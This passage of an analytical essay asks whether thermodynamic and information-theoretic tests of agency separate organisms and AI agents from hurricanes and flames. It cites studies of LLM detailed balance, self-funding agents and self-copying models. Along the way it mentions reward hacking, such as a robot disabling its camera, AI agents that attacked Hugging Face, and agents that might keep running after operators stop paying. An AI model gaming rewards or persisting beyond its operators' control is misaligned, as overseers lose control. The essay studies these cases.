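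The calculation could help a designer avoid wasting a drug. But it reverses the original idea, because the "necessary" information is now the information needed to kill the system. The procedure works equally well for this purpose, which suggests that the goal comes from the person who chooses the viability function and decides whether to raise or lower it.

### Well informed or well placed?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply their definition informally to three cases. A rock's information has very little value, because if someone swaps rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled to dust after a year as would have anyway. A hurricane's information does not have a high value either, because if someone moves hurricanes to other parts of the summer Caribbean, where the water is also warm and the upper air also cold, they will be much the same after an hour. A bird's information does have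 a high value, because if someone moves birds that have stored food to unfamiliar forests, they will not find their stores, and more of them will die within the year.

These verdicts match most people's judgment, and they have a physical basis. A hurricane uses far more energy than a bird, but it depends on conditions that are the same across a wide area, while the bird depends on its memory matching one particular forest.

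Whether a hurricane has valuable information, however, depends on how its surroundings are chosen. Suppose the initial distribution contains two stretches of sea, one warm and one cold, and the hurricane is always over the warm one. Its position then carries one bit of information about the water. Scrambling would put half of the hurricanes over cold water, where they would weaken within a few days. By the definition, the hurricane now has valuable information, although it only formed where the water was warm. A rock that happens to lie out of reach of the waves would qualify in the same way. Stored semantic information therefore does not distinguish a well-informed system from one that is just in a favorable location. Observed information does not clearly avoid the problem either, since the state of the air depends on the water below it, and the heat that feeds the hurricane can show up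 as transfer entropy.

The opposite error occurs with agents in easy surroundings. A zoo lion that is fed every day needs much less information to survive than a wild lion does. Like the forager with plenty of food, it would count as less of an agent, although it might stalk a pigeon just as skilfully.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundary, timescale and initial distribution that give a system the most semantic information, or the most valuable information. They hope this could identify agents automatically. The lion would count as an agent again, because the search would find surroundings in which the lion has to hunt. But the search would also find the two stretches of sea that make the hurricane appear to have a lot of semantic information. Agency is a matter of degree on this proposal, so the lion might still score far higher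 than the hurricane, but nobody has done the calculation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim only that a lot of semantic information is necessary for life, and perhaps not sufficient.

### Who decides what counts as survival?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject utility functions that a scientist supplies, yet they write that their own viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist". They defend it by arguing that it applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that an agent must nearly always continue to exist to achieve anything else. They also hope that someone will eventually derive it from the system's dynamics.

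Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, go further and write that viability is "an emergent property of the intrinsic dynamics" of an agent in its environment, not something imposed from outside. Their examples are the abilities to maintain low entropy and to avoid a death-like state from which the system does not return.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Once someone has chosen expected lifetime as the measure, the laws that govern the forager determine how long it will live, but they do not determine whether lifetime is the right thing to measure. In each of the studies above, the researchers chose the measure, whether it was negative entropy, expected lifetime, the area under daisies or a dose-response curve.

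The choice of function matters because reasonable functions can disagree. Suppose an insect follows a scent to fresh resin and gets stuck. It soon dies, but the resin hardens around it and preserves its body's shape, while insects that never noticed the scent live out their summer and then rot. A year later, the trapped insect's state is much more predictable than theirs. The information about the resin was therefore valuable if the function is negative entropy, but harmful if it is expected lifetime. The two examples that Bartlett and colleagues give also conflict here, since the insect has maintained a fairly low entropy by entering a state from which it will not return.

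Kolchinsky and Wolpert are aware of the weakness. They justify negative entropy with an upper limit on the probability that a system is in one of its viable states:

P(viable) ≤ (log₂ N − S) / (log₂ N − log₂ n), approximately

If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which only 2¹⁰ are viable, and its entropy is 55 bits, it has at most a 50% chance of being viable. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient. Measuring the probability of being in a viable state directly would require a list of those states. For *E. coli*, one estimate is that about one in 2^46,000,000 of the ways to arrange its atoms is viable. Distance from thermal equilibrium is another alternative to entropy, but it is undefined for something like a Bénard cell, which touches a hot plate and a cold one and so has no single equilibrium.

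Defining survival as avoiding a state of no return fits the insect better, but irreversibility alone does not identify death. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly never becomes a caterpillar again. We call this growing up rather than dying because we already regard the butterfly as the same animal.

Organisms that sacrifice themselves raise a different difficulty. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. If the bee is the system and its lifetime is the measure, its information about the intruder has a negative value, like that of the simulated agent that avoids food, even though the bee's senses are working properly. The value becomes positive if the system is the colony, or if the measure is population growth. Bartlett and colleagues allow for this by also counting growth and replication as intrinsic goals, and by treating information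 that speeds up growth as a special kind of semantic information. But the dynamics of bees and colonies are the same under either description, so a biologist who decides that the colony's survival is the goal must already have recognised what the stinging is for.

Goals unrelated to survival are the hardest case. An astronomer may spend decades finding out how far away a galaxy is. If someone scrambled that knowledge, the astronomer would live just as long, so it is meaningless under the theory. A chess program's information about the board has no effect on whether the computer keeps running, and the same may be true of the information AI agents use to carry out tasks for a user. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could answer that viability was meant to capture only what nearly all goals have in common. That is a reasonable aim, but a measure of what goals share can't distinguish between agents whose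 goals differ. An engineer who wants to build a dam and a protester who wants to stop it both need food and shelter, so a function that measures only survival assigns them the same goal.

One could replace survival with whatever the system is trying to achieve, such as a finished dam. The procedure would then identify the information the engineer needs, but someone would have to know the goal in advance. The viability function would also just be a utility function.

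### The free-energy principle

Friston's free-energy principle also starts from persistence. Its free energy is a statistical quantity, not the energy available for work, and it sets an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensory states are, given a model of what causes them. Friston argues that any system that keeps its form behind a stable boundary will behave as if it were keeping this quantity low, either by correcting its model or by acting so that its inputs match the model's predictions. Critics object that such descriptions also fit candles and pendulums. A candle flame keeps its form and has an edge, and two pendulum clocks on the same beam can fall into step, so one could say that each pendulum infers the motion of the other. Friston argued in 2013 that a flame has no boundary of the right kind, because the gas streaming through its surface destroys any stable pattern there.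 In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others accepted that the pendulums fit the description in a minimal sense, but reserved autonomy for systems whose models cover the future consequences of their own actions. This is a good reason to exclude the clocks, but it rests on their inability to anticipate, since they persist perfectly well once in step.

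## At which level of a computer do thermodynamic tests apply?

At the hardware level, a running chess program consists of transistors switching, currents charging wires and a chip giving off heat. At the computational level, the program compares positions and selects a move. Both descriptions are correct, but a physical test of agency can give a different result for each, because entropy, mutual information and viability all depend on which states one counts as different. A wire at 0.70 volts is in a different physical state than at 0.72 volts, but both voltages represent a logical 1.

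### Energy per operation

Nvidia's B200, a chip for training and running AI models, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit arithmetic operations per second. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, around 150 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at 300 kelvin. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would still use about 150,000 times the minimum energy.

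Much of the excess over the Landauer limit comes from moving charge. A wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules from the power supply each time it charges to 0.7 volts. This is about 170,000 times the limit, and one operation charges many wires. The energy is the same whether the wire carries part of a chess move or part of a meaningless number.

In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023), Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues call the Landauer limit "almost useless" for analysing real computers. A process can reach the limit only if nothing restricts how the process works, whereas a real computer has to finish in limited time, with a fixed clock and fixed connections. They note that ribosomes come within about a factor of ten of the limit when they decode RNA. A ribosome is therefore far more efficient than a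 chess computer, but it isn't any better at pursuing goals.

Power use and behaviour can vary independently. A program that steers a robot through a maze could run on a 10-watt processor inside the robot or on a 300-watt desktop computer that controls the robot by radio. If both are fast enough, the robot makes the same moves. The desktop computer might also draw the same 300 watts while it multiplies random numbers in an endless loop and discards the results.

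Power use does carry some information about a program. Engineers have recovered encryption keys from tiny variations in a chip's power use, but they already knew which algorithm the chip was running and used the measurements only to find the keys.

### What a program's logic costs

Stochastic thermodynamics, which covers small or fast systems far from equilibrium, does link heat to logic. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* divides the entropy that flows out of a computer into three parts:

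- The Landauer cost is the fall in the Shannon entropy of the logical states. It is the same for every machine that performs the same calculation on the same inputs.
- The mismatch cost is the extra waste when the inputs differ from those for which the machine is most efficient.
- The residual cost is the waste that remains whatever the inputs are.

At a fixed temperature, the energy lost to mismatch is

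kT × [D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)]

Here p is the actual distribution of inputs, and q is the input distribution for which the machine wastes the least energy. The calculation turns p into p′ and q into q′. D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far p is from q.

Suppose a device erases fair bits with no waste, but 90% of the bits it receives are 0. The Landauer cost is 0.33 kT per bit, because these bits have less entropy than fair bits. The mismatch cost is 0.37 kT, so the device still releases 0.69 kT of heat per bit. If a clock makes the device erase the same bit again, the bit is already 0, so the Landauer cost is zero and the mismatch cost rises to 0.69 kT. *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (2023) applies this kind of calculation to computers that repeat the same physical process on every tick.

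The layout of a circuit also affects how much heat it releases. Wolpert and colleagues consider two devices that each erase one bit without waste. If the two bits always match, they have only one bit of entropy between them, so erasing them together could release as little as kT ln 2 of heat. The two devices erase them separately and release twice as much.

These results show how a program's structure and inputs affect the least heat it must produce, but they do not distinguish a program that pursues a goal from one that doesn't. A program that sorts numbers and never uses the sorted list has the same minimum heat output, until the list is ready, as one that goes on to use it.

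Reversible computing also shows that selecting a good move need not produce any particular amount of heat. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) recounts Charles Bennett's result that a logically reversible computation can in principle avoid the heat produced by erasing information. A chess program could record every step, copy its chosen move and then run backwards to clear the record. An agent that keeps receiving new observations would, like Maxwell's demon, eventually have to erase some of them. But a security camera that records over old footage also erases data, and may erase far more than the agent does.

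### One circuit, several computations

Applying a test at the computational level requires knowing what the machine is computing. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define this by assigning a separate group of physical states, φ(y), to each logical state y. If the program turns y into g(y), the physics must take every state in φ(y) to some state in φ(g(y)). Voltages of 0.70 V and 0.72 V can then belong to the same group, as long as both lead to the same next logical state.

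The same hardware can satisfy this definition for different computations. Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means 1, and "or" if high means 0. Wolpert and Korbel show that some systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on how one reads their states.

An engineer chooses in advance how to interpret the physical states of an ordinary computer, but nobody has done so for a cell or a brain. Without some restriction on the interpretation, one could even interpret a clock's ticks as the moves of a chess game by using a table that pairs each tick with a move, though all the chess would be in the table. Wolpert and Korbel suggest excluding such cases by limiting how much computation the interpretation itself may require.

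A machine's connections to its surroundings can narrow the choice further. If a robot's left wheel turns whenever a wire is at high voltage, relabelling the wire does not change where the robot goes. This is a good reason to include sensors and motors when testing for agency. Wolpert and Korbel list computers that interact with an environment as a subject for future work.

The choice of level can reverse the result of a test. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures apply to any system with defined states and rules of change, including their own example, a program that acts as a food-seeking agent. At the computational level, the agent's information about the food has value because the agent starves more often without it. The same information has no value at the hardware level, because the computer runs just as well whether or not the agent starves.

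The simulated agent's dependence on food is a fact about how the program runs, so we cannot dismiss the computational result just because the agent is simulated. But the programmer wrote the rule that an agent without food starves, and nothing in the hardware requires it. An investigator could write a similar rule to make an agent's survival depend on almost any variable in a program.

### Detailed balance in language-model agents

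In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a test from physics to language models at the computational level. In one task, the model receives a word such as BUZZY, whose letters add up to 100 when numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26. It has to reply with another such word, which can then serve as a new prompt. Each word is a state, and each reply is a transition.

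If the transitions obey detailed balance, every state f has a number V(f), called its potential, such that

ln [P(f→g) / P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

Transitions toward a lower potential are therefore more likely than their reverses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, replied to PERSONAL with ATTITUDE in all 3,500 trials, but replied to ATTITUDE with PERSONAL in only 31 of about 3,500. This is compatible with detailed balance if ATTITUDE comes up over 100 times as often as PERSONAL, because the two transitions then happen equally often. Detailed balance also means no loop of states has a preferred direction.

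GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words in about 20,000 replies, which gave 140 loops of three words to check. For each loop, the probabilities of going around it in the two directions agreed within measurement error. Song and colleagues then studied an agent that used several language models to propose formulas for a dataset. They recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas, fitted a potential to them, and calculated the correlation r between the two sides of the equation above.

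To interpret r, they compared it with one value obtained by sending each transition to a random state and another obtained from simulated data that obeyed detailed balance and had the same number of samples.

| Task | Pairs of states | Measured r | r with random destinations | r with simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
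| Five-letter words beginning with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random-number control (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random-number control (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the control tasks, a model predicted the next number after a random string, and its answer seeded another random string. The states had no meaning the model could use, and the transitions did not obey detailed balance.

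The evidence is strong for the formulas but weaker for the five-letter words, whose r of 0.58 is not far above the controls. The method also requires transitions in both directions, and 18,935 pairs of formulas had them in only one, so the main test covers about 7% of the connected pairs. These one-way pairs were mostly consistent with detailed balance, but they provide only a limit on the ratio of probabilities.

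A computer chip can dissipate 1,000 watts, and so be far from equilibrium, while the transitions between the words or formulas it produces obey detailed balance. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin every minute, the results change from heads to tails as often as from tails to heads, even though the person's muscles use energy throughout. Balance in a coarse description is therefore not evidence against an energy flow, although an imbalance between a molecule's transitions is evidence for one.

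Song and colleagues suggest that the potential reflects the model's estimate of how far a state is from the goal. They wrote a potential as an explicit function of the formula, and about 70% of the agent's more probable transitions between formulas lowered it, while 26% raised it. Formulas with a lower potential did not always fit the data better, so the potential may show what the models favour rather than what the task requires. That could be useful for studying an AI system's preferences. But a marble in a bowl also has a potential, so having one is not by itself evidence of a goal.

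A follow-up study gives a possible explanation for the potential. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, consider training that rewards certain transitions but penalises large changes to the model. The ideal result is

T(i→j) = Q(i→j) × exp(R(i→j)/β) / Z(i)

Q is the probability of a transition before training, R is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(i) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is a number u that depends only on the destination, then

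ln [T(i→j)/T(j→i)] = ln [Q(i→j)/Q(j→i)] + [u(j) − u(i)]/β + ln Z(j) − ln Z(i)

Every term after the Q term is a difference between a number for i and a number for j, so together these terms act as a potential. As β decreases, they increasingly outweigh the original probabilities.

Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose which of eight safety tests to run next. Over eight rounds of training, the model's transitions between tests came to fit a potential better. Song and Zhu then added rewards for particular transitions, regardless of the destination's value. The model still learned to earn more reward, but the fit weakened as the added rewards grew, with r in the final round falling from 0.78 to 0.46.

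Detailed balance therefore depends on the kind of goal a system has, not just on whether it has one. A night watchman who walks from the gate to the warehouse to the office and back to the gate has a clear goal, but his route strongly violates detailed balance. The experiments also used small, predefined sets of states, and Song and Zhu acknowledge that the states of more realistic agents are hard to define. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a direct test of detailed balance in groups of interacting models as future work.

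*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) also applies thermodynamic terms to text. It defines an entropy production for language models, based on the probabilities of text rather than on heat, and measures it with GPT-2. Entropy production tended to be higher for texts in which events cause one another than for texts without a causal order, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of five collections.

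The "temperature" of a language model is likewise a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next word. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two identical copies of GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.01, with one sending messages to the other and receiving no replies. One category of output rose from about 4% to 25% of the receiver's rounds, though the sender rarely produced it. One model can therefore change another's behaviour even when both have the same temperature setting, whereas two cups of coffee at the same temperature exchange no heat on average.

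### Must the hardware take part?

Some researchers think the hardware matters. In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton contrasted ordinary computing, in which any copy of a program runs equally well, with what he called mortal computation, in which a system learns to use the quirks of its own analogue hardware. What the system has learned would not work on another device, so it is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton was interested in such machines mainly because they might use much less energy.

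In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) makes mortal computation a condition for agency. He argues that knowledge is easy to encode in almost any material, since any lasting trace can serve as a record, but a desire has to produce action from within the system. In living things, he argues, small random fluctuations combine to influence what the whole organism does. A digital computer suppresses fluctuations, because a program fails if they flip its bits. He compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire doesn't depend on what the letters spell.

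Kiefer concludes that a system has genuine motivation if and only if its thermodynamics directly implements its thinking. Current AI systems would then have no values to align with ours, however well they behave. He also thinks this explains reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess might turn off its camera.

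Reward hacking is weak evidence for this conclusion, because people also seek rewards in ways that defeat the rewards' purpose, as Kiefer acknowledges in discussing addiction. The contrast between living things and computers is also less sharp than he suggests, since cells suppress random errors too. For instance, the enzymes that copy DNA remove most of the wrong bases they insert.

Kiefer's condition can also separate systems that behave identically. A language model usually picks words using numbers from a program that imitates randomness. An engineer could replace that program with a device that amplifies thermal noise, and Kiefer reports a colleague's suggestion that this would be a first step toward mortal computation. But if each word's probability were the same with either source, the model would pursue a task in the same way. Kiefer's definition of agency is also very broad. He treats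 a fire as a minimal form of life and accepts that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans.

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causes and effects, not its material. Suppose surgeons replaced each of a person's neurons with a device that responded to every input in the same way, including the same random variation. The person would still look for food when hungry and finish a half-written letter, so functionalists conclude that the person would have the same goals as before. Kiefer rejects functionalism for finely graded beliefs because he thinks the physical uncertainty in a brain is itself the uncertainty in its beliefs. This could be true of brains without having to be true of every agent.

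### Software as a closed level

Fernando Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, offer a physical reason to treat software as a level of its own. They call a level informationally closed if knowing the microscopic details would not improve predictions of its future:

I(microscopic past; future of the level | past of the level) = 0

In a working chip, someone who knows all the logical states and inputs can predict the next logical state. Learning that a wire is at 0.72 volts rather than 0.70 does not improve the prediction. If the chip overheats and bits start to flip, the exact voltages do improve it, and the logical level is no longer closed. A related condition, causal closure, concerns interventions. Someone who can set the logical states gains no more control over the program by adjusting the exact voltages within those states.

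This supports applying tests for goal-directed behaviour at the computational level, because that level contains everything relevant to what the program will do next. The hardware still matters for other questions, such as whether a system repairs itself. That depends on who replaces its failed chips, which its logical states do not determine.

Closure does not show that a program is an agent, since an endless loop that multiplies random numbers can be as closed as a maze-solver. But closure could make part of the dispute with Kiefer testable. If the random opening of ion channels helped predict a person's decisions even when one knew the firing pattern of every neuron, that pattern would not be a closed level, and the brain would differ from a digital computer in roughly the way he describes.

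## Do the tests tell AI systems and other optimizers from flames and hurricanes?

Most of the physical proposals cannot distinguish a bacterium from a hurricane, and the four that can do so disagree about AI systems. In the table, "yes" means the system clearly has the property that the proposal links to agency or goals. An asterisk marks a verdict that its proposers gave or suggested. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

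| Proposal | What it measures | What someone must choose first | Hurricane | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics of feedback | Information a controller has about what it acts on | Boundary, variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy reduction | Fall in the Shannon entropy of the surroundings | Variables, coarse-graining | Depends on variables | Depends on variables | Depends on variables | Depends on variables |
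| Maximum entropy production | Rate of entropy production | Boundary, outside constraints | Yes | Depends on heater | Yes | Depends on hardware |
| Dissipative adaptation | Energy absorbed and released on the way to the present state | Macrostates, drive | Perhaps* | No | Perhaps* | No |
| Thermodynamics of prediction | Information about the next input | System, signal, time step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
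| Causal entropic forces | Entropy of possible future paths | Variables, horizon, source of randomness | No | No | No | No |
| Kauffman's autonomous agents | Self-reproduction and a work cycle | Boundary of the individual | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Closure of constraints | Whether a system rebuilds the structures it depends on | Boundary, timescale | No* | No | Yes* | No* (model alone) |
| Constructor theory of knowledge | Whether the content of information keeps it in existence | Which information, which environment | No | Yes (its design) | Yes (its genes) | Yes (its weights) |
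| Semantic information | Viability lost when information is scrambled | Boundary, timescale, initial distribution, viability function | No* | No | Yes* | Depends on funding |

A candle flame gets the same verdicts as a hurricane, except that a lit wick is a borderline case of information that preserves itself. A chess program gets the same verdicts as a language-model agent except in the last row, because its moves usually don't affect whether its computer keeps running.

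Every system in the table has some information about its surroundings and what they will do next, so having such information cannot show that a system has goals. The information test is more useful for ruling systems out, since a thermostat with a broken sensor cannot hold a room at 20 °C, however powerful its heater is. The causal entropic forces test excludes too many systems, since even a bacterium fails it when it stays near food and gives up other options.

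Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a physical reason for treating bacteria and hurricanes differently. A flow of heat is enough to keep a Bénard cell out of equilibrium, and a hurricane is similar. In other systems, including bacteria, one part acquires information about another and uses it to keep that part, or itself, out of equilibrium. But the Maxwell's demon made of two small circuits also uses information in this way, and nobody has identified a goal that it pursues.

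The most important false negatives are AI agents that pursue tasks without maintaining themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, would fail both Kauffman's test and the closure test. Neither test measures how effectively a system pursues a goal.

### An agent that pays its own rent

An AI agent's result on the survival test depends on who pays for its computing. Suppose an agent has paid this month's rent on the computer it runs on and must earn next month's by choosing between two tasks, only one of which pays. Using clues in the customers' messages, it picks the paying task 95% of the time.

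Viability can be defined as the probability that the agent will still be running next month. The agent's viable states are easy to list because they are the ones in which its account can cover the rent.

To scramble the agent's information, an experimenter replaces its messages with those sent to an unrelated agent. It then picks the paying task half the time, so the value of its information is

0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45

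If an agent picks the correct one of two equally likely options 95% of the time, its choice carries 0.71 bits of information about which option is correct. All 0.71 bits are semantic here, because the agent would be more likely to shut down without them.

Suppose a sponsor pays the rent for a year in advance. The agent will still be running next month even if someone scrambles its messages, so the value of its information falls to zero. But it still reads the same messages, picks the paying task just as often and earns the same money. The test therefore measures how much the agent depends on its information to keep running, not how competent it is.

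Partial funding can even reverse the ranking of two agents. If an agent needs the payment with probability d and picks the paying task with probability q, the value of its information is

d × (q − 0.5)

An agent that is right 95% of the time but needs the money only one month in five scores 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 scored by an agent that is right 60% of the time but always needs the money.

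A longer timescale would restore some of the value, because the prepaid agent will need its earnings after the year ends. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend choosing a timescale over which information can affect survival, which for humans ranges from about a tenth of a second to a century. But no timescale restores the value if a company will always pay the agent's costs.

The test also doesn't measure sophistication. A one-line script that accepts whichever task carries a "verified" label would also score 0.45 if the label were right 95% of the time. Dependence is still worth knowing about because an agent that earns its own rent may keep running after its operator stops paying.

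### Four boundaries around one model

A language model can be part of several larger systems, and the survival test gives a different result for each.

The smallest system is the file of stored weights. Suppose a company keeps ten models on a disk, each trained for customers in a different country. If someone swaps the files between countries, all ten will still be on the disk tomorrow, so the information they hold about their customers has no survival value over a day. It may have some over a year, because the company may delete models that answer customers in the wrong language.

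Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a bug, and the assistant's viability is measured by how long the conversation lasts. With the right code, the assistant fixes the bug in one reply and the programmer leaves. With someone else's code, the conversation lasts an hour. The correct information therefore has negative value, as it does for the bacterium that swims away from food, even though the assistant did its job well.

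A long-running agent includes its memory, its account and the program that keeps restarting it, so it can depend on its information as in the rent example. But it is unclear whether the agent survives if the operator replaces the language model and keeps the memory and the account. Negative entropy does not settle this, because a system could keep its entropy low while becoming a different system. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

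A data centre together with its staff comes much closer to maintaining itself. Technicians replace failed chips and managers pay for electricity, so the centre and its staff restore many of the constraints they depend on. Their information also has a high survival value, because the centre might shut down within days if someone swapped its temperature readings, repair orders and bills with those of another site. But the same is true of a data centre that only stores old films, and much of the relevant information is in the heads of the staff, so this result shows very little about the language model.

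All of these boundaries are valid, so a claim that "the AI" does or does not depend on its information to survive is incomplete unless it specifies the system.

### Self-maintaining agents

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents that earn enough to cover their own running costs. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Each agent was a language model with long-term memory, tools and internet access. Each call to the model used up some of the agent's budget, and an agent with no budget left counted as dead. The researchers assigned no tasks, but the agents could try to earn money online.

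None of the agents earned enough to keep running. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and in May the researchers began giving them an allowance of $15 a day. In June one agent sold a collection of its essays for $5, the first money any of them had earned on its own.

The allowance worked much like the prepaid rent. Once it began, the agents could keep running without finding paid work, so their information about such work would have had little survival value. The researchers did not test this by scrambling the agents' inputs.

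Masumori and colleagues conclude that a language model that is good at solving assigned problems can be much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it running. This is consistent with the difference between competence and self-maintenance, but the agents also faced obstacles unrelated to their abilities, such as the phone numbers and human-verification tests that many websites require.

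The experiment had no control group, and the researchers changed the agents' software and instructions as it went on. Under the original instructions, the agents had no independent goals and were not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed this passage and described the agents as artificial life instead. The agents then did far more without being prompted, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description from behaviour that emerged by itself.

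### Self-copying models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied reproduction instead. In the main design, a small language model outputs a program, which Hintze calls its genome. Running the program trains a new model to output the same program, and any errors in the output are mutations. A population of 100 models competed for offspring under a fixed computing budget. Over 16 generations, the average share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

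The experiments also provide an unusually clear test of Deutsch's definition of knowledge. In one lineage, every error in the program's code was fatal, but errors in comments, which the computer ignores, could survive. All 20 offspring of a model with a misspelled comment inherited the misspelling. Another lineage carried a short story in its comments. The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps while the program kept copying itself. Deutsch's definition counts the working code as knowledge, but not the story.

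Reproduction did not give the models foresight. When Hintze selected parents only for using few resources to develop, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. In another design, models copied their own weights and mutated the copies. In 12 populations, mutations disabled the line of code that produced further mutations, so those populations made perfect copies and stopped evolving.

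Copying a larger model by training a new one takes a lot of computation and loses much of the original's ability. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained language model, to train a new model with the same design. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

Hintze argues that language models are not so different from organisms under a thermodynamic definition of life, because they need energy, and training turns electrical energy into an ordered model. But a trained model stored on a disconnected disk can keep its order for years without using energy, as a crystal can and an active bacterium cannot.

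The small models also relied on outside software to run their programs and sample their outputs. Hintze replies that viruses rely on host cells in a similar way. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a reproducing system must build everything itself, but it does not show that the models have closure of constraints.

### Measuring persistence and influence

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) requires an agent to be able to persist and to affect its surroundings. The paper tests this with a simulated system that moves around a ring, suffers damage and draws on a budget to act.

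The size of the viability kernel measures persistence. The kernel is the largest set of safe states in which the system always has the resources to take an action that keeps it in the set, whatever happens by chance. Empowerment measures influence, counting only sequences of actions that the system has the resources to carry out.

| Version of the system | States in the viability kernel | Empowerment over two moves (bits) |
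|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64 | 1.66 |
| Effect of a move no longer depends on its timing | 64 | 1.12 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.15 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 |

The results show that influence can fall while the ability to persist stays the same. Requiring both would exclude a crystal, which lasts but has no actions to choose from, and a parked car, which has working controls but cannot maintain itself. The agent with prepaid rent would still pass, an advantage over the scrambling test, because having more money does not remove any of its options. But an agent that chose its actions at random could also pass, since both measures concern what a system could do, not what it does.

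Tsiokos warns of false positives with an example in which an outside clock determines a system's next state. An investigator who mistakes the clock for the system's action would calculate one bit of empowerment, when the system has none. Treating the winds that steer a hurricane as the hurricane's own actions would be the same mistake.

The paper assumes that the investigator already knows which variables are actions, and its budget is an abstract number, not an amount of energy. A further measure, meant to show whether the system behaves like a stable object, gives mixed results. Repair improved it from the worst possible value to the best in one experiment, but in the comparison above, the version without repair scored better than the complete version. Tsiokos also states that empowerment is not a theory of goals.

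### Measuring agency from predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, use the following ratio to measure how well a system's states and actions predict what happens next:

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. P cannot exceed 0.5 in a classical system. A simulated double pendulum, which has no actions, scored about 0.48. A simulated running robot that had learned to move by trial and error scored 0.33, and the paper attributes the lower score to agency.

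The formula suggests a simpler explanation. The numerator cannot exceed H(S′), so if S, A and S′ all have the same entropy, P cannot exceed one third. Adding a third variable can therefore lower the score even if that variable has nothing to do with agency.

Hafez and colleagues also set three conditions for agency:

- The present state does not fully determine the action.
- The action affects the next state.
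- The uncertainty about the next state, given the present state and action, differs from the uncertainty about the present state and action, given the next state.

The last condition often adds nothing. The difference between the two uncertainties is

H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A|S)

In a steady state, H(S′) equals H(S), so only −H(A|S) remains. This term is nonzero exactly when the present state does not fully determine the action, which the first condition already requires.

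A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position therefore fails the test, as does a language model that always selects its most probable next word. The chess program could pass if it chose between equally good moves at random. But a hurricane could also pass if someone counted its changes of direction as actions, because they are partly unpredictable and affect where it goes next.

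The same quantities work better for detecting faults. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot or its surroundings. A monitor based on these quantities detected about 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one based on the robot's reward. Such a monitor could help an engineer notice that an AI system is losing control of its surroundings, whether or not the system counts as an agent.

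### Criteria without thermodynamics

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. He called this method the intentional stance, and a system qualifies as an agent if the method reliably predicts its behaviour. It works well for a chess program, since anyone who knows the game can predict that the program will usually protect its queen. Someone who assumed that a hurricane wants warm water would often be wrong, because hurricanes often move over cold water or land and weaken.

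The intentional stance can distinguish systems that are physically almost identical. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Both deliveries could use the same energy and require the same information to keep the drone in the air, so a test based on energy or survival could give them the same score. But an observer has to know the drone's goal to predict where it will go. Like Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals, the intentional stance depends on how much the observer knows.

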